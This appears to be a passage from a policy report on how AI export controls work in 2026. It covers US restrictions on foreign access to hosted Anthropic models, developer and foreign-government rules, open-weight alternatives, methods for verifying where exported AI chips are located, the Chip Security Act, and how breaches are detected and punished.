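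Allied governments had little influence over any of this. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays another outlet's report, attributes their exclusion to a decision by the administration. Canada was in an especially awkward position because Anthropic had given its government access to a Mythos model earlier in June. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) describes a debate there about whether middle-sized countries could get guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, which sells an alternative to American models, called the order a "massive wake-up call".

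### Is a question to a model an export?

Suppose an engineer in Toronto sends a question to a model in a Virginia data centre and receives an answer. To require a licence, the US Commerce Department has to show that something controlled has gone to Canada. It could point to the model's weights, the answer, or the use of the model.

Rozenshtein notes that the weights are the clearest example of technology, but they never leave the data centre. A control on them would mainly affect the developer's own staff, because the deemed export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California as sending it to that colleague's own country. An Indian engineer who works directly with the weights in San Francisco might need a licence, but an ordinary user in Delhi would not. Rozenshtein warns that this could keep foreign researchers from fixing the problems that worry the government.

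The Commerce Department has a stronger argument for controlling a model's answers. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model explains how to make a controlled machine tool, its answer could need a licence, just as an engineer's email might. Just Security adds that a foreign adversary may not need the weights if it can get controlled information by asking the hosted model.

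That argument supports control over some answers, but the June letter covered all of them. A user abroad who asked Fable 5 to translate a menu, for example, would receive no controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models but not the controlled items their answers might help someone make. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The outcome would then depend on a technical dispute about those safeguards, and the government has not published its evidence.

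Use of the model is the weakest basis for controlling access. After its 2009 opinion on rented computing power, BIS issued two more, in 2011 and 2014, and companies came to rely on all three as meaning that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on BIS's website in June. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

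Commerce might reply that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The *Review* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, but the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison helps Anthropic, but distillation can give a rival a useful product without reconstructing the original, so a court might see it as a more serious leak.

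Commerce also had trouble matching its legal grounds to the scope of its order. It relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order restricted foreigners from every country. It also relied on a section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

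Anthropic's supporters also make a weak argument. The *Review* suggests that Fable 5 might have qualified for the EAR's exclusion of published software because so many people could use it. Publication normally means that people can obtain the software itself, but users could only send Fable 5 questions. Nobody outside Anthropic and its hosting partners could obtain the model.

Sanctions law might not have solved the government's problem either. The Treasury already uses an emergency powers act to forbid some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred using that act to restrict "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

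An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may decide that there is nothing left to rule on. The November rule did not settle whether Commerce had exceeded its powers, because it works by controlling chips. Based on the arguments made so far, Commerce could probably defend an order limited to particular kinds of answers, or to model weights, much more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

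### The unpublished US framework

The White House had begun work on a more regular procedure before the June letter. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains that developers would then release the models to trusted partners chosen with the government. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but Mondaq notes that developers may find it hard to refuse the request when refusal could bring national security scrutiny.

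On 4 August officials showed companies the resulting framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, a developer should limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

The government has not made the framework public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public does not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).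 The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration had asked US developers not to give the institute models before release, but reversed this by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The institute can again test US models before release, but its access seems to depend on Washington not repeating the request.

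A foreign company therefore has no published criteria to meet. If it is left out of a first release, it cannot tell whether the developer or the government excluded it.

### Developers' own rules

No published US rule generally requires a developer to get a licence before letting a Chinese company query a model running in the United States. The remote access rule can affect those who train or supply models for such companies, but only through the chips they use abroad. In most cases, the developer's own policy keeps the Chinese company out.

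The simplest policy is to restrict access by country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models directly in China, Russia or Iran, and try to block connections from there. Customers in those countries may be able to get access through another seller. When OpenAI tightened its blocking in July 2024, Microsoft said that its eligible business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

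Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025 and refuses companies controlled by owners in places it does not serve, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. The Irish start-up that wanted to rent chips in Norway was 43% Chinese-owned, so it would pass the 50% test. But its Chinese shareholder could appoint three of the five directors, and Anthropic would probably treat that as control if it saw the shareholders' agreement. A model developer is less likely than a data centre to see such an agreement, because many of its customers are small and sign up online.

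Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A nationality check at registration could have let Anthropic keep serving Americans after the June letter. It would also mean collecting identity documents from millions of people to prepare for an order that might never come.

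Developers also release their riskiest models in stages, as with Glasswing and Daybreak. When only a small group has access, the developer can know each user and watch for misuse. But the developer also decides who can repair their systems first, and may favour its best customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence institute RUSI, describes current standards for access as fragmented and ad hoc.

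Developers' terms usually forbid customers from using a model's answers to train competing models. This is hard to enforce against a patient rival. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so the developer has to notice what the accounts have in common. By the time it closes them, the rival already has the answers.

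### Rules in the buyer's country

The buyer's government can also decide which models its residents may use. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers that offer general-purpose models there, wherever they are based. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in 4E091. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

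Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives developers procedural rights, including a chance to be heard, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

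Under measures in force since August 2023, a company in China must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. The measures do not cover a company that uses a model internally without offering it to the public.

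These powers let the EU and China control what enters their markets, but they do not help when a developer or the US government cuts off supply. A European official can order Anthropic to withdraw a model from Europe but has no comparable power to order the company to restore access.

### What a foreign buyer can expect

Suppose a software company in Lyon builds its main product on a US model. Its protection depends on who ends the service, and how.

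| | Private letter to the developer | Published US rule | Developer's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for the buyer; 90 minutes for the developer in June | Three days for the November 2026 rule, about four months for most of the Diffusion Rule | Depends on the contract; about two weeks when OpenAI tightened its blocking in China |
| Reasons | The government decides what to disclose | BIS publishes an explanation with the rule | Often just a reference to the terms of service |
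| Appeal | The developer can seek a licence or appeal within the department; the buyer may have to sue | Anyone can comment; an exporter can apply for a licence and answer a proposed refusal | A request to the developer, or a contract claim |

A published rule is usually the best of these for the Lyon company, because it can read the text, see whether the rule applies and look for another supplier. The company may still get little notice, but BIS must at least describe what it is restricting, and every developer with a similar model faces the same rule. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that companies had until January 2026 to comply with some parts of the Diffusion Rule.

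When a restriction is imposed by letter, the company might learn of it only when its product stops working. Its right to appeal is doubtful because the order is addressed to someone else. Even Anthropic was poorly placed to appeal, because appeals against BIS's decisions normally go to the head of BIS, who in June would have had to overrule the cabinet secretary who had signed the letter.

If a model put power grids at risk, four months' notice would be far too long. Urgency can justify acting before giving reasons, but it doesn't justify withholding them afterwards. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a clear and transparent process set out in law. War on the Rocks goes further and argues for the kind of standing body that the June order deliberately avoided creating.

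A large bank can negotiate several months' notice before losing access to a model, as well as help with moving to another one, while a start-up normally has to accept the developer's standard terms. Neither kind of contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because a developer cannot promise to disobey an export control.

### Models that anyone can download

The Lyon company could avoid most of these risks by running a published model on its own servers. A developer can stop issuing new versions, but it cannot disable the copies that people already have. Licence terms also have limited force. For example, Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models withheld rights from companies based in the EU, but the files still worked there.

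Running such a model takes few chips. A trillion weights at 8 bits each need 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 has 80, so 13 chips could hold them. In practice an operator would use two eight-chip servers, with a combined TPP of 253,312, about 2% of the limit in the November rule. Serving millions of users would take far more chips.

Models with published weights also limit what a government gains by restricting a hosted one. When Anthropic tested the behaviour that had worried officials, it found that several weaker models could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. If Anthropic is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did little to reduce the specific danger described in the report. It did deny them any other advantages Fable 5 had over rival models, which may have been what the government cared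 about.

The August framework does not cover published models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models. Officials could ask an American developer to let them test a model before it published the weights, but they could not expect Moonshot, a Chinese developer, to agree.

Foreign buyers are already using the alternatives. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. The figure overstates their share of the whole market because large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead. Low prices probably explain much of the growth, but a buyer that saw Fable 5 become unavailable on a Friday evening now has a reason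 to keep a copy of a Chinese model ready, even if it still pays for an American one.

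## Checking that chips stay where they were sent

A seller applies for licences and checks its customer before the chips leave. The buyer can then store them, resell them or send them to another country, and BIS will learn of it only if somebody checks. Ansari points out that US chip controls depend on detecting diversion, the movement of chips to an unauthorised place, user or use, but that the rules themselves give officials no means of detecting it.

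Avellar and Grunewald describe six ways to check where chips are, and they think all six could be in use within about a year. "Auditor" in this table means a private firm accredited by BIS, which does not yet accredit any.

| Method | Who could do it | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Low | Not invasive | No estimate; software could do much of the work |
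| Site inspection | BIS or an auditor | High | Invasive | No estimate; heavy on staff time and travel |
| Video from fixed cameras | BIS or an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Less than a visit |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | BIS or an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Less than a visit |
| Random return requests | BIS or an auditor picks the chips, and the owner ships them | High | Relatively invasive | No inspectors' travel, but embassies need storage and trained staff |
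| Signal delay | The chip designer runs the servers, and exporters or users start the check | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |

A "high" rating means that even a state-backed buyer would find the method hard to evade. These ratings, like those for customer checks, are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results.

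### Following the paperwork

To trace documents, the checker picks a random sample of exported chips and checks that the names, quantities and destinations match across the licence, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement for each. The checker then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's record of what arrived. BIS already has the power to do this, but it is unclear how often it does.

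The method works best for direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, the checker needs the reseller's records and may need help from the reseller's government to get them. Records can also be false, which is why Avellar and Grunewald rate the method low. But it is cheap, and it produces the lists of serial numbers that inspectors need later.

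### Visiting the data centre

Before a site inspection, the operator sends the inspectors its licence, shipping and receiving records, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. On site, the inspectors count the chips and check a random sample of serial numbers against what the operator reported to BIS. They photograph the equipment and write a report listing any discrepancies. BIS can consult this report when the operator next applies for a licence.

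When BIS checks a site, it often lacks a good list of the chips that should be there today. Its licence and export records show only how many chips companies have shipped to the site over the years, and its general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs. BIS has required such logs, with reports twice a year, from data centres it approved in advance as "validated end users". Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it could require logs more widely.

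An inspector can notice a large discrepancy even without a perfect list. If the buyer claims to have installed 1,000 eight-chip servers in a building with a two-megawatt power supply, most of the servers must be somewhere else or switched off, because together they would draw more than ten megawatts.

Serial numbers alone are weak evidence that chips are where they were sent. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men linked to Super Micro had staged replica servers for an inspection. Inspectors should therefore also confirm that the machines work and that the people showing them round are who they claim to be. Inspectors can verify the identity of a chip cryptographically when it is switched on, but this takes longer than reading a label.

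BIS cannot visit every foreign data centre. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would leave it short of resources. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports and for sites where another method has raised suspicion.

### Watching by video

A video inspection costs less because nobody has to travel. In one version, the data centre installs fixed cameras that mark their footage with the time and place, and a digital certificate shows which camera recorded it. Each camera is in view of another, so anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. On the agreed day, BIS or an auditor connects over an encrypted link, and staff show the building, server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers.

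The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with sealed cameras, and United Nations inspectors once used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. The IAEA's cameras are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial model that seems suitable, but could not confirm that it records time and location the way they want.

In the other version, a staff member carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have someone open a server, or read out a code for staff to write down and hold up. The auditor then compares the footage with the inventory and export records. This version needs no installation, so it suits a quick check after a warning.

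Video inspections are less trustworthy than visits mainly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Inspectors can reduce this risk by giving unpredictable instructions and by using laser scanners that detect movement independently of the cameras.

### Asking for chips back

BIS could also ask owners to send in chips for inspection. It would first need a registry of serial numbers and owners, from which it or an auditor would choose chips at random. The owner of each chosen chip would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chip, compare it with the records and return it. BIS would investigate if a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came.

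Data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Returning a few chips on request would add little to this work, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could lend replacements from a reserve.

The cost to the owner is also small. At $2 per chip-hour, the owner loses $336 in rent if a chip is away for a week, or $2,688 if the whole eight-chip server has to stay off. Requests would be more awkward for some of Nvidia's newer rack systems, in which two AI chips share a board with another processor.

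The US government would have more to arrange, because embassies would need secure storage and people who can tell a genuine chip from a fake. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country, but does not prove it.

### How many chips to ask for

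If a fraction *f* of a large stock is missing, a random request has a chance of 1 − *f* of picking a chip that is still there. The chance that *n* requests all do so is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 requests give a 95% chance of finding one:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951

If only 1% are missing, it takes about 299:

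1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.950

With 59 requests and 1% missing, the chance would be only about 45%.

Once a stock is large, its size makes little difference, so 59 requests work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. Very small stocks need fewer requests. If five of 100 chips are missing, 45 requests give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The proportion of chips missing matters much more. A thousand missing chips are 5% of a stock of 20,000 but only 0.1% of a stock of a million. With the larger stock, BIS would need 2,995 requests for the same 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. BIS would do better to sample each country or each owner separately. If a front company has sold every chip it bought, a single request to that company should be enough to reveal a problem.

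The formula assumes that every request for a missing chip exposes the problem. If only 90% do, and 5% of the chips are missing, the check needs 66 requests instead of 59.

A chip can also be missing for an innocent reason, such as having broken and been replaced. Suppose honest owners replace 0.45% of their chips in a year and nobody updates the registry. BIS would then have about a 74% chance of picking at least one replaced chip among its 299 requests. Unless owners reported replacements promptly, BIS would spend much of its time investigating chips that had broken.

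Inspectors can use the same calculation when they decide how many serial numbers to read during a visit.

### Timing a signal

GPS works badly for locating AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls and are not secure enough against falsification.

The alternative is to time a message over the internet. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with its own secret key, so the landmark can verify which chip answered. The landmark also measures how long the exchange took.

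Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most about 5 milliseconds each way:

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It could be much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the direct distance is about 7,500. Messages between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A short delay therefore shows that a chip is nearby, but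 a chip with a long delay could be near or far.

IAPS applied the method to a chip that should be in Tokyo, using a landmark in Osaka. Messages between data centres in the two cities take 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and rules out China. If the chip were in Shanghai, the message would take about 24.24 milliseconds, which would only put the chip within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka. An official could then no longer rule out China and would have a reason to ask questions, though the delay would not prove that the chip was there.

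Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them, but the result is still a region rather than an address. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. It must be within 400 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out China but leaves parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. That is enough for an official worried about smuggling to China, but it doesn't show whether the chip has left Malaysia.

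Another document called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with academic researchers, describes how a working system might operate. Landmarks would start by timing messages among themselves to learn how local networks behave. Each would then test a chip about 20 times and keep the shortest time, which contains the least unnecessary delay. The system would flag a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days, because a single bad reading may come from a network fault. The document cites research that achieved accuracy of about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

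IAPS thinks several dozen landmarks would be enough to check for smuggling worldwide. Several would probably be enough for a continent far from any restricted country, such as South America. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need them closer together, with each landmark covering one large city or subregion. IAPS estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate for the servers is much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over 100,000 chips, that would be $25 to $125 per chip each year, while a chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

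The method can check a chip only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so it can't detect diversion while the chip is being shipped or stored. It also works only if people with physical access to the chip can't extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

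Avellar and Grunewald are probably generous in rating the delay method "high". They define "medium" as the rating for a method that a sophisticated opponent could evade, and they accept that such an opponent could interfere with the timings. IAPS expects the method to deter people who fear getting caught, but does not expect it to work every time against a determined state. One safeguard is to calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, because no signal can travel faster. But a 10-millisecond round trip would then mean that a chip could be up to 1,500 kilometres away instead of 1,000, and IAPS suggests that landmarks might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

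### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced optional location software for its customers in 2025. Tom's Hardware noted that being optional limited the software's value against smuggling, since a smuggler would not install it.

The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, also has an ordinary commercial purpose. According to a technical description from Nvidia, a small program on the host computer sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service, which monitors their condition and uses cryptography to check their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates the chips' location from this data and from communication delays.

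On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its staff will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. A single very large data centre can hold more than 100,000 chips.

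Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not list the chips affected, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has also not disclosed any penalty for customers that fail to comply.

The software may not help much with older chips. Voltgrid News relays a report that Nvidia supports the necessary identity check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would leave out the H100 and H200. Engineers have demonstrated a basic delay check on H100s, so the limit seems to be in Nvidia's product rather than the method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates, according to the same report, that checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is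 usually enough to identify the country, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

The requirement also leaves out foreign buyers that keep their chips for their own use, such as banks and manufacturers. Nvidia, which profits from each sale, will run the system meant to show where its products went. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by operating some landmarks itself or having an independent firm do so.

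### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some of these voluntary measures mandatory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and that July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026.

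Under the committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

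Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including site audits and signal-based location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) notes that the committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, and that Commerce could waive some requirements if they threatened US competitiveness. Chip companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

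The bill is close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, Banking Committee chair Senator Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Both chambers still have to vote on this one, and the president has to sign it. If he signs it in late December, Commerce will have until late December 2027 to impose the requirement.

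The bill may do little about chips already abroad. Under the March text, the duty applies when a company exports, reexports or transfers a chip. An H100 installed in a Malaysian data centre in 2024 might therefore need no mechanism until its owner sells it, moves it to another country or changes its use.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random site audits and that its deadlines are too long. Commerce could easily meet the first objection by stating in its rules that the periodic audits will be unannounced. The one-year deadline is a maximum, but agencies often use all the time they have.

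### Feasibility, privacy and buyers' trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said its representatives had told him the company could do what the bill asks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has since announced that it will require location software for a class of customers, so it can hardly argue that the idea is unworkable, but the announcement doesn't establish whether the software can withstand a determined opponent.

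On privacy, IAPS argues that delay checks do not let anyone monitor a chip against its owner's will, because the owner uses them to support a claim about where the chip is. This is less reassuring if the owner must make the claim to buy more chips. Still, a delay check needs only a chip's identity and some timings. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including data on how the chips are running, and sends it to a supplier that may also do business with the owner's competitors. Commerce could avoid this problem by requiring only the information needed for the location check.

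Opponents also worry that a tracking feature would give attackers a new way in. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that a software update would use the chips' existing security features and add no new weakness to the hardware. This is a good answer about the hardware, but any program that runs on thousands of machines and connects to outside servers can contain bugs. The risk would be greater if the same system could also switch chips off, which is a good reason to keep location checks separate from remote shutdown.

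Foreign buyers may care less about the technical details than about who controls the system. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A government that already wants its companies to buy domestic chips can use a tracking law as another argument for doing so, regardless of what the tracking software does.

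Buyers in other countries have more to gain. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a regional base in Malaysia. He worried that the November rule was burdening honest customers who had already passed checks and could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would adopt Nvidia's free software if it helped those customers get approval.

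IAPS similarly argues that better location checks could reduce the need for restrictions on whole countries. A Malaysian operator would then accept tracking in return for a faster licence. BIS has not offered this exchange. If it adds tracking and keeps the current licence requirement, foreign buyers will face both and have more reason to look for another supplier.

### Private auditors

Most of these checks need staff, and BIS does not have enough. Avellar and Grunewald, following an earlier IAPS report, propose that BIS accredit private auditors. Exporters could hire them voluntarily, or BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence. The auditors would trace documents, visit sites, direct video walkthroughs, choose chips for return requests and review sellers' customer checks.

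BIS would publish a list of approved auditing firms and a standard form for their reports, which the firms would upload to a central system. The auditors would need access to some confidential export filings to know how many chips to expect at a site. BIS would still decide whether a discrepancy was serious enough to investigate, and only the government could impose a penalty.

BIS already relies on private, independent laboratories to test H200 chips sold to China. It could forbid auditors, like those laboratories, to have a financial stake in the sale, but an auditor that depends on an exporter for repeat business may still be reluctant to report it. BIS could assign auditors instead of letting exporters choose them, and repeat a few audits itself to check the results.

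Private auditors would have no right to enter a foreign building, so the exporter would have to get the buyer's consent in the sales contract, preferably with a clause allowing visits at short notice. Some governments may also object to private firms collecting evidence on their territory for the US government.

### Combining the methods

Avellar and Grunewald recommend running cheap checks all the time and expensive ones when something looks wrong. Suppose BIS licenses 10,000 B200s for an operator with five data centres in Malaysia. An auditor would trace the documents for a sample of the chips and visit each site once the servers are running. The operator would register every serial number, and landmark servers in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore would check the chips' locations each day.

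Suppose 64 chips stop responding one morning, and the operator says it has shut down eight servers for repairs. That afternoon the auditor asks for a video walkthrough and has staff open three of the servers to show the serial numbers. If these match the register, the auditor waits for the chips to come back online. If they don't match, or if the operator keeps postponing the walkthrough, BIS asks the operator to return several of the chips within 48 hours or sends an inspector. Separately, 59 random return requests a year give BIS a 95% chance of discovering a loss of 5% or more, even if the daily checks have missed it.

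Two imperfect methods can be much better than one. If delay checks would expose 70% of diversions and return requests 60%, using both would expose:

1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 88%

This holds only if the two methods fail for different reasons, but they share a weakness. Return requests, inspections and video walkthroughs all rely on a list of which chips should be where, and so does the delay check when it is used to notice that a chip has stopped responding. If a chip was never listed, none of these checks will show that it is missing.

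The IAEA concentrated on checking known nuclear facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme there in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After that failure, it began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities when deciding what to inspect. BIS could similarly compare the chip register with factory output, customs data and large new demands for electricity.

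Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. The Malaysian operator could pass every check while renting all 10,000 chips to a company in Shenzhen, and BIS would need the operator's customer records to find out.

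## Finding and punishing breaches

BIS seldom catches chips on their way to a forbidden buyer. More often, investigators notice something odd, such as a new company placing huge orders or an export-controlled server in Shanghai, and then try to find out who sold the chips and what the seller knew.

### How a breach comes to light

Some cases begin with an informant. An anonymous tip prompted Singapore's investigation of AI server sales, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, and police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025. An employee may know that the named customer is false even when every document looks correct. In April 2025 two US senators proposed that BIS pay informants a share of any resulting fines.

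Other cases begin with data. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged possible diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024. Journalists can buy customs records from commercial firms, but the records may show only that a server reached Malaysia, not what happened to it next. They also have gaps, and trade data investigator William George told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that US air freight data get little scrutiny.

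Officers sometimes stop chips in transit. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that four people sent about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China in two shipments and that law enforcement disrupted two more (CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S*). A Texas investigation led to the seizure of more than $50 million worth of chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025).

Public documents can also show where chips have ended up. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Shanghai, where a company had pledged it as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte, which says it follows the law. It is unclear whether the United States had authorised the shipment.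 CNN found that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, on the Entity List since 2001, had recorded buying four H200s for $250,000 in October 2026.

In both cases the buyer had disclosed the chips itself. Journalists are much less likely to find chips whose owners don't disclose them.

### Penalties and their reach abroad

| Measure | Who decides | What it requires | Reach outside the United States |
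|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | BIS | A settlement or an administrative finding | Can cover foreign companies, but is hard to collect from one with no US assets or business |
| Criminal conviction | A US court, after the Justice Department brings charges | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, or a guilty plea | Usually requires an arrest in the United States or extradition |
| Entity List | A committee of US departments | Reasonable cause to believe the company is a risk | Restricts suppliers anywhere, if the goods are subject to the EAR |
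| Halt to supply | The seller | The seller's own judgement | Stops the seller's own sales, but not necessarily those of resellers |
| Foreign prosecution | The other country's authorities | A breach of that country's law | Depends on that country's powers |

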